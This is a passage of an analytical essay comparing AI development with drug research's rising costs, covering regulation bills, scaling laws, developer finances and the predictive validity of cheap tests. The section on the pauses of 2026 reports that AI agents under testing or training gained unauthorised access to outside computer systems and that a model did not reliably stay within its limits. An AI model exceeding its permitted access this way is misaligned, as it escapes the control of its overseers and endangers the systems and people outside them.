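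Two proposals from the left go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require developers to get government permission before building qualifying models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also permanently ban systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would require AI companies to get a federal charter and renew it every ten years, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports. High-risk systems would need approval before release.

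The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that officials could use an approval system to punish companies they dislike, a particular danger when the product can generate speech. Investors would want a higher return to accept this added risk, which is unrelated to a model's safety.

None of these proposals is law, and Congress has passed little on AI. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects more activity once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

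### The pauses of 2026

AI developers themselves imposed the first costly restrictions on AI research. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems.

In response, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after another incident, it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal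 tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its limits.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside testing of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident prompted this delay, and that Anthropic may extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

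It is too early to call this a ratchet, because pauses are temporary and a ratchet needs requirements that outlast the accidents that prompted them. OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first and came only weeks later, as one would expect if each accident led to stricter rules, but OpenAI had already lifted the first restrictions by then. Better evidence would be a rule, such as a required security check before every large training run, that is still in force after a year without incidents.

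Unlike the FDA, developers also have a commercial reason to relax unnecessary rules, because they lose sales to rivals by keeping them. The ratchet is therefore more likely to hold if governments write the pauses into law. Anthropic's chief executive asks for something close to that in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a powerful new model to build its successor.

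### How much progress a delay costs

The table shows how much gain in the best ECI score would be lost if all AI progress stopped for each length of delay, assuming the score otherwise rises 15 points a year.

| Delay | Share of a year | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | 4% | 0.6 |
| 30-day review | 8% | 1.2 |
| Six-week training delay | 12% | 1.7 |
| 60-day review or wait | 16% | 2.5 |
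| 90-day wait | 25% | 3.7 |

These are upper limits, because when one company pauses, its rivals carry on and its own engineers can usually work on something else. The actual loss depends on whether the delay affects research, release or revenue.

If progress stops for two weeks while a developer keeps paying for staff and computers, the year's cost per ECI point rises by 4%. Growth in capital spending, with steady ECI gains, raised that cost by 77% in a year. A halt would need to last about 23 weeks to have the same effect.

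A review before release, by contrast, can delay models without slowing the rate of progress. Suppose a developer plans to release models on 1 January and 1 July, and a new law adds a 30-day review. The models come out on 31 January and 31 July, still six months apart, as long as the developer works on the second while the government reviews the first. The best models available to the public stay a month behind where they would have been, so a forecaster should make the predicted dates a month later and keep the same rate of progress.

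Delay may hurt the developer's revenue more than it sets back the capability available to the public. With a six-month lead over cheaper rivals, the $5 billion model has to earn profit at a rate of $10 billion a year to recover its cost before the lead ends. Losing one month of the lead raises that rate to $12 billion, and losing two raises it to $15 billion. The lead does not shrink if rivals have to wait as well, but a rival that releases an open-weight model abroad might not have to.

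AI developers can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, whereas a drug earns nothing and helps nobody outside a trial until the FDA approves it. Rules about release therefore mainly reduce revenue, while rules about internal use can slow research directly. If a new generation of models took six months to build, and Amodei's proposed wait stopped all work on the next one, each generation would take eight or nine months. In practice, engineers could keep working with the previous model's help, so the delay would depend on how much better the new model is at AI research.

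### What a drug-like burden would require

Suppose an AI equivalent of the 1962 law raised the cost of computing for a given training run 2.3-fold. With a fixed budget, a developer could then afford less than half as much computation. Based on the relationship Cunningham and colleagues found between computation and the ECI, its best model would score about 5.4 points lower, a loss of roughly four months of progress at the recent rate. The full loss would be larger, because the developer could also afford fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But if AI budgets kept growing by 77% a year, they would make up for the higher cost in about a year and a half.

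Current rules come nowhere near doubling the cost of developing a frontier model. If a model costs $5 billion to develop, including research, then $100 million of safety tests and audits adds 2%.

A rule could be that expensive if it closely followed drug law. It would make the developer prove that a model is safe and useful, rather than make the government prove that it is dangerous. It would have to require long trials with real users, because laboratory tests alone would be quicker and cheaper. The developer would need separate evidence for each use, such as medical advice or legal work, and would have to start again after any substantial change to the model. Having to start again might be the most damaging requirement for a company that releases a new model every few months, because the trials could take longer than the model stays competitive.

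Even then, the result would be a single jump in cost. Regulation alone would reproduce Eroom's law only if the burden kept growing by about 8% a year. That growth would be hard to notice while AI budgets grow by tens of per cent a year. It would matter much more once spending levelled off, because developers could no longer cover the extra cost with larger budgets.

The deadline in the American AI Security Act is worth watching because it keeps a review from delaying a developer by more than 60 days. If Congress removed the deadline after an accident, as it did for drugs in 1962, a review could last as long as the government wanted.

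## Third test: is spending rising faster than it can be used well?

Regulators made new drugs more expensive to develop, but drug companies chose to raise their research budgets decade after decade, even as each extra dollar produced fewer drugs. The 2012 paper attributes part of this to a "throw money at it" tendency, in which companies spent more without knowing what the extra money would buy.

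AI budgets are growing much faster than drug budgets ever did. But AI developers know more than drug companies do about what they are buying, because they can estimate how much a larger training run will improve a model before they pay for it. They are much less sure how much money the improvement will earn.

### Why drug companies kept adding money

The 2012 paper suggests several reasons. Research had been profitable for decades, so companies had little cause to question their spending on it. The first company to launch a new type of drug often earns more than the second or third, so it was worth paying extra to finish sooner. Managers in large companies may also have measured their own success by the size of their budgets.

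Failure also took years to become apparent. Nearly 14 years passed between patent and launch, so a company that doubled its budget in 2000 would have waited until about 2014 to learn which drugs the extra money had produced.

Even then, luck made the results hard to interpret. Sullivan (2024), in *Cancer medicines*, cites an analysis of company accounts in which the breast cancer drug trastuzumab earned a return of about 3,400%, while some other cancer drugs lost more than three-quarters of the money invested in them. He quotes Scannell as saying that while a few companies are winning, "it's very hard for other people to walk away from the game".

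Suppose each project costs $1 billion, has a one in ten chance of earning $8 billion, and otherwise earns nothing. On average, companies would lose 20% of their money. But if each company ran ten projects, about a quarter of the companies would have two or more successes and make a profit of at least 60%. Those companies would look well managed, and the rest could point to them as proof that research pays.

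Easy money makes this worse, because companies also start work on their less promising ideas. As Scannell told the podcast Beginner's Mind, "When capital is freely available, the average quality is going down".

Still, waste can explain only a small part of Eroom's law. If half of all research spending in 2010 had been useless, cutting it would have doubled efficiency, reversing only one of the six or so halvings since 1950. To explain the whole decline, companies would have had to waste 79 of every 80 dollars.

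### What happened when companies cut research

The 2012 paper named spending cuts as the most likely remedy in the short term. A company can reduce its budget without waiting for better science. But the paper warned that companies that had spent without knowing what the money produced might be just as poorly informed when choosing what to cut.

Some large companies did cut research spending. In 2011 Pfizer announced that it would cut about $1.5 billion from its planned 2012 research spending and leave most of its site at Sandwich in England. AstraZeneca also closed research sites. Its scientists reported in 2018 that 19% of its drug candidates were getting through phase 3, up from 4% before 2011. But AstraZeneca had also changed how it chose candidates, which may explain far more of the improvement than the cuts do.

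Cutting research spending raises approvals per dollar immediately, whether or not the cut was wise. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year and wins approval for four drugs a year, or 0.5 per billion dollars. If it cuts its budget to $6 billion, it will still win about four approvals a year for the next few years, because those drugs are already in late trials, and the ratio will rise to 0.67. The company will not know for about a decade whether it cut wasteful spending or research that would have produced new drugs.

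The industry as a whole never really tried cutting its spending, which roughly doubled in real terms after 2010. The timing also suggests that cuts didn't cause the improvement. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, point out that the trend seems to turn in 2010, the last year in the 2012 paper's data and before Pfizer announced its reductions. Scannell and his co-authors had guessed correctly that the law would not hold, according to Molecule's *Dr Jack Scannell Pharma's Evolving Landscape*, but the most likely reason is better genetics, which is the explanation Scannell now gives.

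### Measuring the return in advance

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as computation grew:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Loss is inversely proportional to C^0.05, where C is the computation used in training. Halving the loss therefore multiplies the computation needed by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million. Smaller improvements need less additional computation, but still a lot.

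| Increase in computation | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 11% |
| 70-fold | 19% |
| 1,000-fold | 29% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% |

The 70-fold row is about the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Developers use such curves to plan by training a series of small models, fitting the curve and extending it to the size they are considering. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. Drug companies can't run a $100,000 trial that predicts the outcome of a billion-dollar programme.

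### A paradox or a plan?

Toby Ord finds it strange that anyone took these curves as good news. In his essay for Forethought, he notes that computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows faster than about the third power of what they want from it. Here, the computation grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss.

Gwern Branwen in effect takes the opposite view, that developers had always planned for diminishing returns. He made the point at Econlib two months before Ord's essay, replying to the economist Scott Sumner, who had suspected that extra data would improve models less and less. For Gwern, the bad news would be a model that did worse than the curve predicted. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on his website, makes the same distinction.

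According to rumours at the time, new models from three leading companies had disappointed. Gwern listed several possible explanations. A training run might have failed for technical reasons, or the new models might have used only ten times GPT-4's computation instead of a hundred. The models might also have predicted text as well as expected without getting better at useful tasks. Only some of these explanations would be a reason to expect slower progress.

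Ord and Gwern agree about the curve, but Ord asks how long anyone can afford to follow it, while Gwern asks whether it should surprise developers. Gwern has the better case on the narrower question of whether developers are spending blindly on research. A company that pays ten times as much for an 11% fall in loss may be making a bad investment, but it isn't spending blindly if it predicted that fall.

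Ord also explains why the spending might be a good investment. If revenue grows fast enough as models improve, developers can make money even though the technical gains are small for their cost. He adds that if revenue grew faster than computation, each developer would want to spend as much as it could, and the industry would shrink to a few very large companies, which is a fair description of the frontier today.

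### What later scaling work changed

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. For the same computation, a smaller model trained on more text did better. Their best-known example was Chinchilla. Smaller models are also cheaper to run. Gwern puts the difference at perhaps a factor of ten and thinks it is a large part of why prices fell so quickly.

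The Chinchilla curve also includes a floor, a loss that remains however good the model is, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. Halving the loss above that floor takes about 90 times the computation on Hoffmann's fit, and nearer 50 times on later refits of the same data.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.2, of which 1.7 is unavoidable. With 90 times the computation, the avoidable 0.5 falls to 0.25 and the total to 1.95, a drop of 11%. The 2020 curve would have predicted a 20% drop, so Ord is right that the newer curve looks worse. But the extra computation has also halved the gap to the lowest possible loss, a limit that the 2020 curve did not include.

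Better algorithms also lower the cost. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that training computation grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows twelvefold a year. On the 2020 curve, halving the loss would take ten years from growth in computation alone, but about five and a half years with better algorithms included.

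Since 2024, developers have spent more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and on letting models reason longer before they answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord finds that reinforcement learning scales poorly. He finds that letting models reason longer, using 100 times the computation per question, typically raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%, though some models level off sooner.

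Whether that is a good deal depends on the question. If a quick answer costs one cent and a long one costs a dollar, 100 long answers cost $99 more than 100 quick ones and yield 60 more correct answers, or $1.65 per additional correct answer. A firm would gladly pay that for a software fix but probably not for sorting an email. The developer pays this cost again for every question, whereas it pays to train the model only once.

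### Why a small fall in loss can be worth a lot

Loss is an average over every word, and most words are easy or don't matter much. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word solution to a math problem, and only ten words depend on getting the reasoning right. If the model gives each of those ten words a 10% chance, it will almost never produce the whole solution, but at 90% each it will succeed about 35% of the time.

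A word the model gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total loss, and a word it gives a 90% chance adds 0.1. Raising all ten words from 10% to 90% therefore lowers the total by 22, or 0.022 per word across 1,000 words. If the average loss was 2.0, it falls by about 1%, which takes only 25% more computation according to the 2020 curve.

The improvement may not come on those ten words. *AI scaling myths* argues that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, whereas users care about new abilities, which follow no known law. So far, larger models have gained new abilities. Gwern writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3, more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, surprised most people, including him, because the benefits of scale continued. But developers were far better at forecasting how well GPT-3's successors would guess the next word than at forecasting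 what those models would be able to do.

The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* argues that poor returns on the average question would matter little if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its author isn't sure whether such spending thresholds exist.

So AI developers face uncertainty similar to the drug companies', but later in the process. They can predict a model's loss but have to guess how valuable the model will be. They find out within months of release, while drug companies wait 14 years.

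### Paying for the same discovery twice

A scaling law describes what one developer gets from one training run. It leaves out waste across the industry, such as several companies solving the same problem separately.

Drug companies often duplicate one another's research. Sullivan reports that failed programmes against a single cancer target, the IGF-1 receptor, may have cost about $1.6 billion in total. The leading AI developers also keep many of their methods secret, so they probably repeat one another's experiments, including the failed ones. If five developers did identical research, four-fifths of their spending would produce nothing new for the field. The real share is unknown but surely smaller, because they try different things and learn from each other's products.

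Some duplication comes from competition rather than ignorance. Suppose two developers compete for $36 billion in profits, before research costs, and divide it in proportion to their research spending. If each spends $5 billion, each earns $18 billion and keeps $13 billion. If one doubles its budget, it takes two-thirds of the market and keeps $14 billion, while its rival keeps $7 billion. The rival then does better by doubling its budget too, which leaves each with $8 billion. Each decision makes sense on its own, but together they have spent an extra $10 billion to divide the same market.

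Real AI spending also enlarges the market, so the loss is smaller than this. But developers appear to set budgets with rivals in mind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, finds that Anthropic expects to lose to competitors unless it can "close the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Drug companies had the same motive to launch first.

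### How many researchers can work at once?

Extra money also stops being useful if people or AI agents can't divide the work. Trammell's Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. Twice as many factories can make twice as many cars, but two research teams may duplicate each other's work by discovering the same algorithm.

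He identifies two limits. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and researchers have to coordinate to avoid duplicating work. Suppose a project takes twelve months, three of which are training runs that must happen in sequence. Even if a hundred times as many researchers could finish the other nine months' work in under three days, the project would still take just over three months. The developer would have paid for a hundred times as many researchers to finish the project about four times as fast.

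In Trammell's model, research proceeds at the pace of whichever is scarcer: the researchers and computers, or the technology for using them in parallel. He includes software for managing teams of AI agents in the second category. The result for AI that automates its own research depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, progress accelerates as standard models predict.
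- If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology under study, progress still accelerates, only later.
- If it improves just enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off continuing acceleration.

AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. But they also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

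None of this is good evidence that developers are wasting money on excess researchers now. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit, and says almost nobody has measured the alternative. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. If 1,000 agents did hardly better than 100, a developer would know it had reached the limit with its current tools.

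### What developers are spending and earning

Most figures on developers' finances are unaudited. Anthropic filed its accounts for the first half of 2026 with the US securities regulator, but half-year accounts usually don't get a full audit. OpenAI's figures come from news reports based on unnamed sources and investor presentations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
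| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Cash in reserve | Over $100 billion | $131 billion |
| Planned or committed spending on computing | $856 billion | $441 billion to about $800 billion |

The operating losses are Financial Times figures, reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI therefore spent about $2.35 per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic about $1.03. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic a positive operating margin of 11% for the quarter, but that figure is adjusted, which normally means it leaves out some costs.

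The two companies sell similar products and follow similar scaling laws, so an investor can't judge from the laws alone which of them is spending well. Anthropic's success also gives its rivals a reason to keep spending, much as a few very profitable drugs kept other companies in research.

According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) puts its 2025 cash burn at $8 billion. OpenAI expects to exceed its cash forecast even though it also expects 2026 revenue of $35 billion, 16% more than it had forecast.

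CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in cash in 2027 while revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue arrives as cash, OpenAI's total spending would rise about 80%, from about $80 billion to $145 billion. If revenue only doubled and spending went ahead as planned, the company would burn $75 billion a year instead of $40 billion, which its reserves would cover for little more than a year.

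Plans for computing are larger still. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion, then raised the figure to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That is more than 24 times its expected revenue for 2026, though it would spend the money over several years. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments differ. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion and Mowshowitz gives about $800 billion, possibly because they count different contracts.

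These commitments make AI spending harder to reverse than a drug company's annual research budget. If a developer finds next year that a bigger model earns too little, it may still have to pay for computers it ordered this year.

Investors have become more cautious. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that AI shares fell worldwide and that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had secured about $15 billion. Investors seldom judged drug companies this quickly, because they had to wait years for trial results.

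Idle computers would be one of the first signs that spending was rising faster than it could be used well. Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the first half of 2026, but by December The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Rents on older chips also fall whenever better ones arrive, so new servers sitting idle at several companies at once would be stronger evidence.

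## Fourth test: do cheap early tests pick the right candidates?

Researchers in both fields have far more ideas than they can afford to try in full, so they use cheap tests to choose among them. A drug company tests compounds on proteins, cells and animals before it pays for trials in people. An AI developer trains small models and runs benchmarks before it pays for a large training run. If the cheap tests are poor at predicting which candidates will work, more candidates fail at the expensive stage and each success costs more.

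The 2012 paper attributes part of Eroom's law to a "basic research–brute force" bias, meaning that drug companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would raise a compound's chance of working in patients. AI developers would be making the same mistake if they tested many more ideas on small models and benchmarks without producing more useful models. Their tests are probably better than the drug industry's, mostly because developers learn within months whether a test was right. But this advantage is much larger in mathematics and software than in work that is hard to grade.

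### From sick animals to single proteins

In older drug research, a chemist made a compound and tested it on an animal with something like the human disease. If the animal improved a little, the chemist altered the molecule and tried again. This was slow, but a single test showed whether the compound got into the body, whether it was poisonous and whether it did anything for the disease.

Molecular biology let companies start by screening compounds against a single protein instead. A hit shows that the compound binds to the protein, but not that it will reach the protein inside a patient or that blocking the protein will treat the disease.

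*Managing risks in drug discovery* (Kannt and Wieland, 2016) calls the first kind of problem technical risk and the second translational risk. A company can usually reduce technical risk by making and testing more molecules. But if it has chosen the wrong protein, a better molecule won't help. Companies often choose a protein based on published academic work, much of which is unreliable. When industry researchers tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, they confirmed the main findings of only six.

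According to the 2012 paper, a small molecule's chance of getting through human trials stayed roughly flat while screening tools improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley say that candidates are now more likely to fail than they were in the 1970s. Neither claim quite proves that screening failed, because a company with better candidates might attempt harder diseases.

The 2012 paper also reports that, among drugs companies first tested in people between 1993 and 2004, about 32% of biologics won approval, compared with only about 13% of small molecules. Companies don't find biologics by screening big chemical libraries, and many biologics replace or block a protein whose role doctors already understand, as insulin does. The gap fits the idea that choosing the right protein matters more than screening more compounds. But antibodies also tend to bind more selectively than small molecules, so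 fewer may fail for toxicity, which would widen the gap even if mass screening worked well.

Antibiotics are a clearer case. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) reports that tests of a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against single targets around 2000. A compound can block a bacterial enzyme in a test tube but fail to get inside a living bacterium, and a test in an infected mouse would reveal that failure at once. Some of the difference may be because the later researchers were looking for antibiotics that the earlier ones had missed.

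### How much a better test is worth

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to compare the value of better tests with the value of more testing. It works as follows:

1. Each candidate has a true value, which is how well it would do in patients, and a score on the test. Both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
2. The correlation between score and true value, ρ, represents the test's predictive validity, or how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking in patients. A test with a correlation of 1 ranks them perfectly, and one with a correlation of 0 is no better than a coin toss.
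3. A candidate is good if its true value is above a threshold. Stricter regulators and better existing drugs both raise this threshold.
4. The company takes forward only candidates whose scores are above a second threshold. The more candidates it screens, the higher it can set this one.
5. The model then calculates what share of the candidates taken forward are good.

Their main result is that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number screened. Many people working in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 too small to notice.

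The table applies their equations to a case in which one candidate in 100 is good. It shows the share of a company's choices that are good if it takes forward the best-scoring one in 100 or one in 10,000.

| | Best 1 in 100 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5 | 13% | 34% |
| Ten times as many candidates | 23% | 46% |
| Correlation of 0.6 instead | 19% | 52% |

A company that takes the best one in 100 candidates gains more from screening ten times as many than from using the better test, but the reverse is true for a company that takes the best one in 10,000. Early mass screening may therefore have been a sensible investment, and expanding it later a much less sensible one.

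Several mediocre tests don't replace a good one. In another version of the model, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. With two tests at 0.7, it takes 33 candidates to find a good one, and with three tests at 0.6, it takes 70. In both cases, a larger share of the candidates that pass are bad than with the single test.

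Adding a test can even make the choices worse if the new test agrees closely with the old one but only weakly with results in patients. Agreement between two tests is therefore poor evidence that either one predicts those results.

The exact numbers depend on assuming bell curves, though Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and mostly got similar results. The model applies mainly to early research, where fewer than about one candidate in ten is good. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the combined correlation of all the tests before human trials from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters phase 1.

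### A simpler illustration

The same trade-off shows up in a simpler calculation, which is an illustration and not part of Scannell and Bosley's model. Suppose a company screens n candidates and takes forward only the one with the best score. If scores and true values are both measured in standard deviations from the average, a candidate with a score of y has an expected true value of ρy. The expected true value of the winner is therefore

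ρ × M(n)

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution.

M(n) grows slowly, from 2.51 for 100 candidates to 3.85 for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.60, screening 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's expected true value from 1.51 to 2.31. But if the company can only screen that many by switching to a cruder test with a correlation of 0.39, the expected value is 1.50, no better than screening 100 candidates with the original test.

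The company might easily miss this, because its best score has still risen from 2.51 to 3.85. A manager who judged the research by its test scores would think it had improved a lot, and would learn otherwise only from the trials, years later.

The formula also makes the antibiotic result less surprising. M(n) is about 2.9 for 300 compounds and 5.3 for ten million. If the later screens had half the correlation of the old animal tests, their winner would on average have been slightly worse, despite coming from more than 30,000 times as many compounds.

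### Why good tests go out of use

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average validity of the tests in use fell because companies stop using good tests once those tests have led to effective drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, led to such good ulcer drugs that companies had little further use for the models. Bad tests don't lead to cures, so researchers keep using them. Average validity can therefore fall even if no individual test gets worse.

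Cancer research shows how long a poor test can last. Scannell and colleagues describe how the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells from 1955, then switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells in 1985. These cells grew fast. Some blood cancers double in size in one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Drugs chosen for killing fast-growing cells could cure some childhood leukaemias but did little for most patients with advanced cancer. Researchers had known since the 1960s that a cancer's growth rate predicts its response to these drugs.

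From around 2000, companies turned to drugs that block the products of cancer-causing genes. They changed their theory of cancer more than their tests, which still relied heavily on fast-growing, genetically uniform cells. An advanced tumour in a patient usually contains many genetically different groups of cells, some of which can resist the drug. By 2018, only about 5% of US patients with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from an approved drug of this kind.

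Drug companies find it hard to learn how good their tests are. They never see how rejected compounds would have done in patients, and they would need results from hundreds of compounds to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. A company that pays for a better test also can't keep most of the benefit. Once it shows in a trial that a target works, its rivals can pursue the same target without paying for the test. A new compound is much easier to protect with a patent.

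Some companies don't seem to try very hard to choose the right animal model. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 of the documents that companies give doctors before a first human trial. Fewer than a third included any justification for the choice of animal model.

*The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) calls the collapse of predictive validity the core problem behind the rising cost of drugs. The evidence is indirect. The claim can also be circular, like the low-hanging-fruit claim, if drug failures are the only sign that a test was bad.

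Hepatitis C provides some independent evidence. Research on drugs that attack the virus directly was impractical until scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells. Companies used that test to screen and improve compounds, and went on to develop very effective drugs. This shows that a good test can make drug research on a disease practical, but not that tests in general got worse between 1950 and 2010, which nobody has measured.

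### Evidence from genetics

Human genetics offers a better check, because an inherited mutation shows what happens in people when a protein is missing or overactive. In 2003 scientists found that some families with very high cholesterol had an overactive form of the protein PCSK9. Other people, who had a broken version, had very low cholesterol and were protected from heart disease. Companies developed antibodies that block PCSK9, and regulators approved them in 2015. Kannt and Wieland contrast those 12 years with the 15 years or more that a drug project often takes.

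*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works more generally. The researchers matched 29,476 pairings of a drug target and a disease against databases that link genes to diseases. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to an approved drug as those without it. The figure rose to 3.7 where the support came from a disease caused by a single gene.

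In most disease areas, the advantage was largest in phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. One would expect this if genetics helps companies choose the right protein. It would be harder to explain if companies with good genetics departments were just better at running trials.

The genetic evidence often came too late for anyone to use. Among 38 approved pairings with known dates, 18 gained genetic support only in the year of launch or later. The result therefore shows that genetic evidence can predict success, but it shows less about whether companies have been using that evidence to choose candidates.

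Support from inherited genes also explains only a small part of the recovery since 2010. Only 4.8% of the pairings now in human trials have such support. If those succeed 2.6 times as often as the rest, they raise the total number of successes by about 8%, but approvals have roughly doubled. Scannell credits genetics in a broader sense, which also includes better laboratory models of genetic diseases. The 4.8% also leaves out mutations that arise within tumours, which many newer cancer drugs target.

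Companies have tested only about 1.1% of genetically supported pairings in people, so they could use this evidence much more. Drug Target Review attributes some of the success of Vertex and Regeneron to choosing diseases with very strong genetic evidence. But most genetic links will not lead to a drug. In type 2 diabetes, approved drugs target four of the 19 genes known to cause single-gene forms of the disease, but only two of the 645 genes that larger studies have linked to it since 2020.

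### Small training runs as screens

In AI, the closest equivalent of an animal test is a small training run. To choose the mix of text for a large model, a developer trains small models on several mixes and compares them. Because a small language model is the same kind of system as a large one, there is good reason to expect its results to correlate with the large model's more closely than results in mice correlate with results in people.

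The evidence mostly suggests that small early tests pick the right candidates. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites many successful predictions, including an accurate forecast of a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. It also warns that researchers can't confirm that results from small runs will hold at a larger scale without training a larger model.

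*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) tested how small a model can be and still predict how a change in training data will affect a large model. The effects were much the same in both even when the small model was 175 times smaller, but models 370 times smaller tended to predict poorly.

If cost is proportional to size, a test run 175 times smaller than a $500 million final run costs about $2.9 million, and a hundred such tests would cost more than half as much as the final run. A developer might therefore want to keep its tests small while its final runs grow. If final runs grew fivefold a year and the tests stayed the same size, the ratio of final run size to test size would rise from 175 to 370 in under six months. The safe ratio for frontier models may well be different, but any fixed test size would eventually become too small.

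Researchers usually train every small model in these tests with the same settings so that the comparison is fair. But Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation*, found that a minor change in those settings can reverse the result, because different data need different settings. Similarly, giving every drug in an animal test the same dose favours whichever drug suits that dose. They recommend judging each mix of data by its results with settings tuned for it. In tests on 23 mixes, their adjusted method made small runs agree strongly with large, fully tuned ones.

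Chance is another source of error. To study it, the *DataDecide* (2025) project trained 1,050 models, using three random starting points for each combination of 25 data mixes and 14 model sizes. Even at the largest size, a billion parameters, the standard deviation in accuracy between otherwise identical runs could be up to two percentage points on most tasks.

With that much random variation, if one mix of data is truly one point better than another, a developer who trained one model on each would pick the worse mix about 36% of the time. With three runs on each, that falls to about 27%. Repeating a test reduces errors from chance, but it wouldn't have corrected the errors that Wang and colleagues found, because the same unsuitable settings would have biased every run.

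Developers can catch mistakes like these later, because every large training run shows whether the small runs before it were right.

### Benchmarks as screens

Small runs usually predict a large model's loss or benchmark scores, so they can be only as useful as those measures. Suppose a small run's score correlates at 0.9 with the large model's score, and the large model's score correlates at 0.6 with usefulness to customers. If the small run provides no other information about usefulness, its correlation with usefulness is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Scannell and Bosley make the same point about drugs. An early test can look very successful because the candidates it picks pass the next test, even if neither test is good at predicting whether a drug will help patients.

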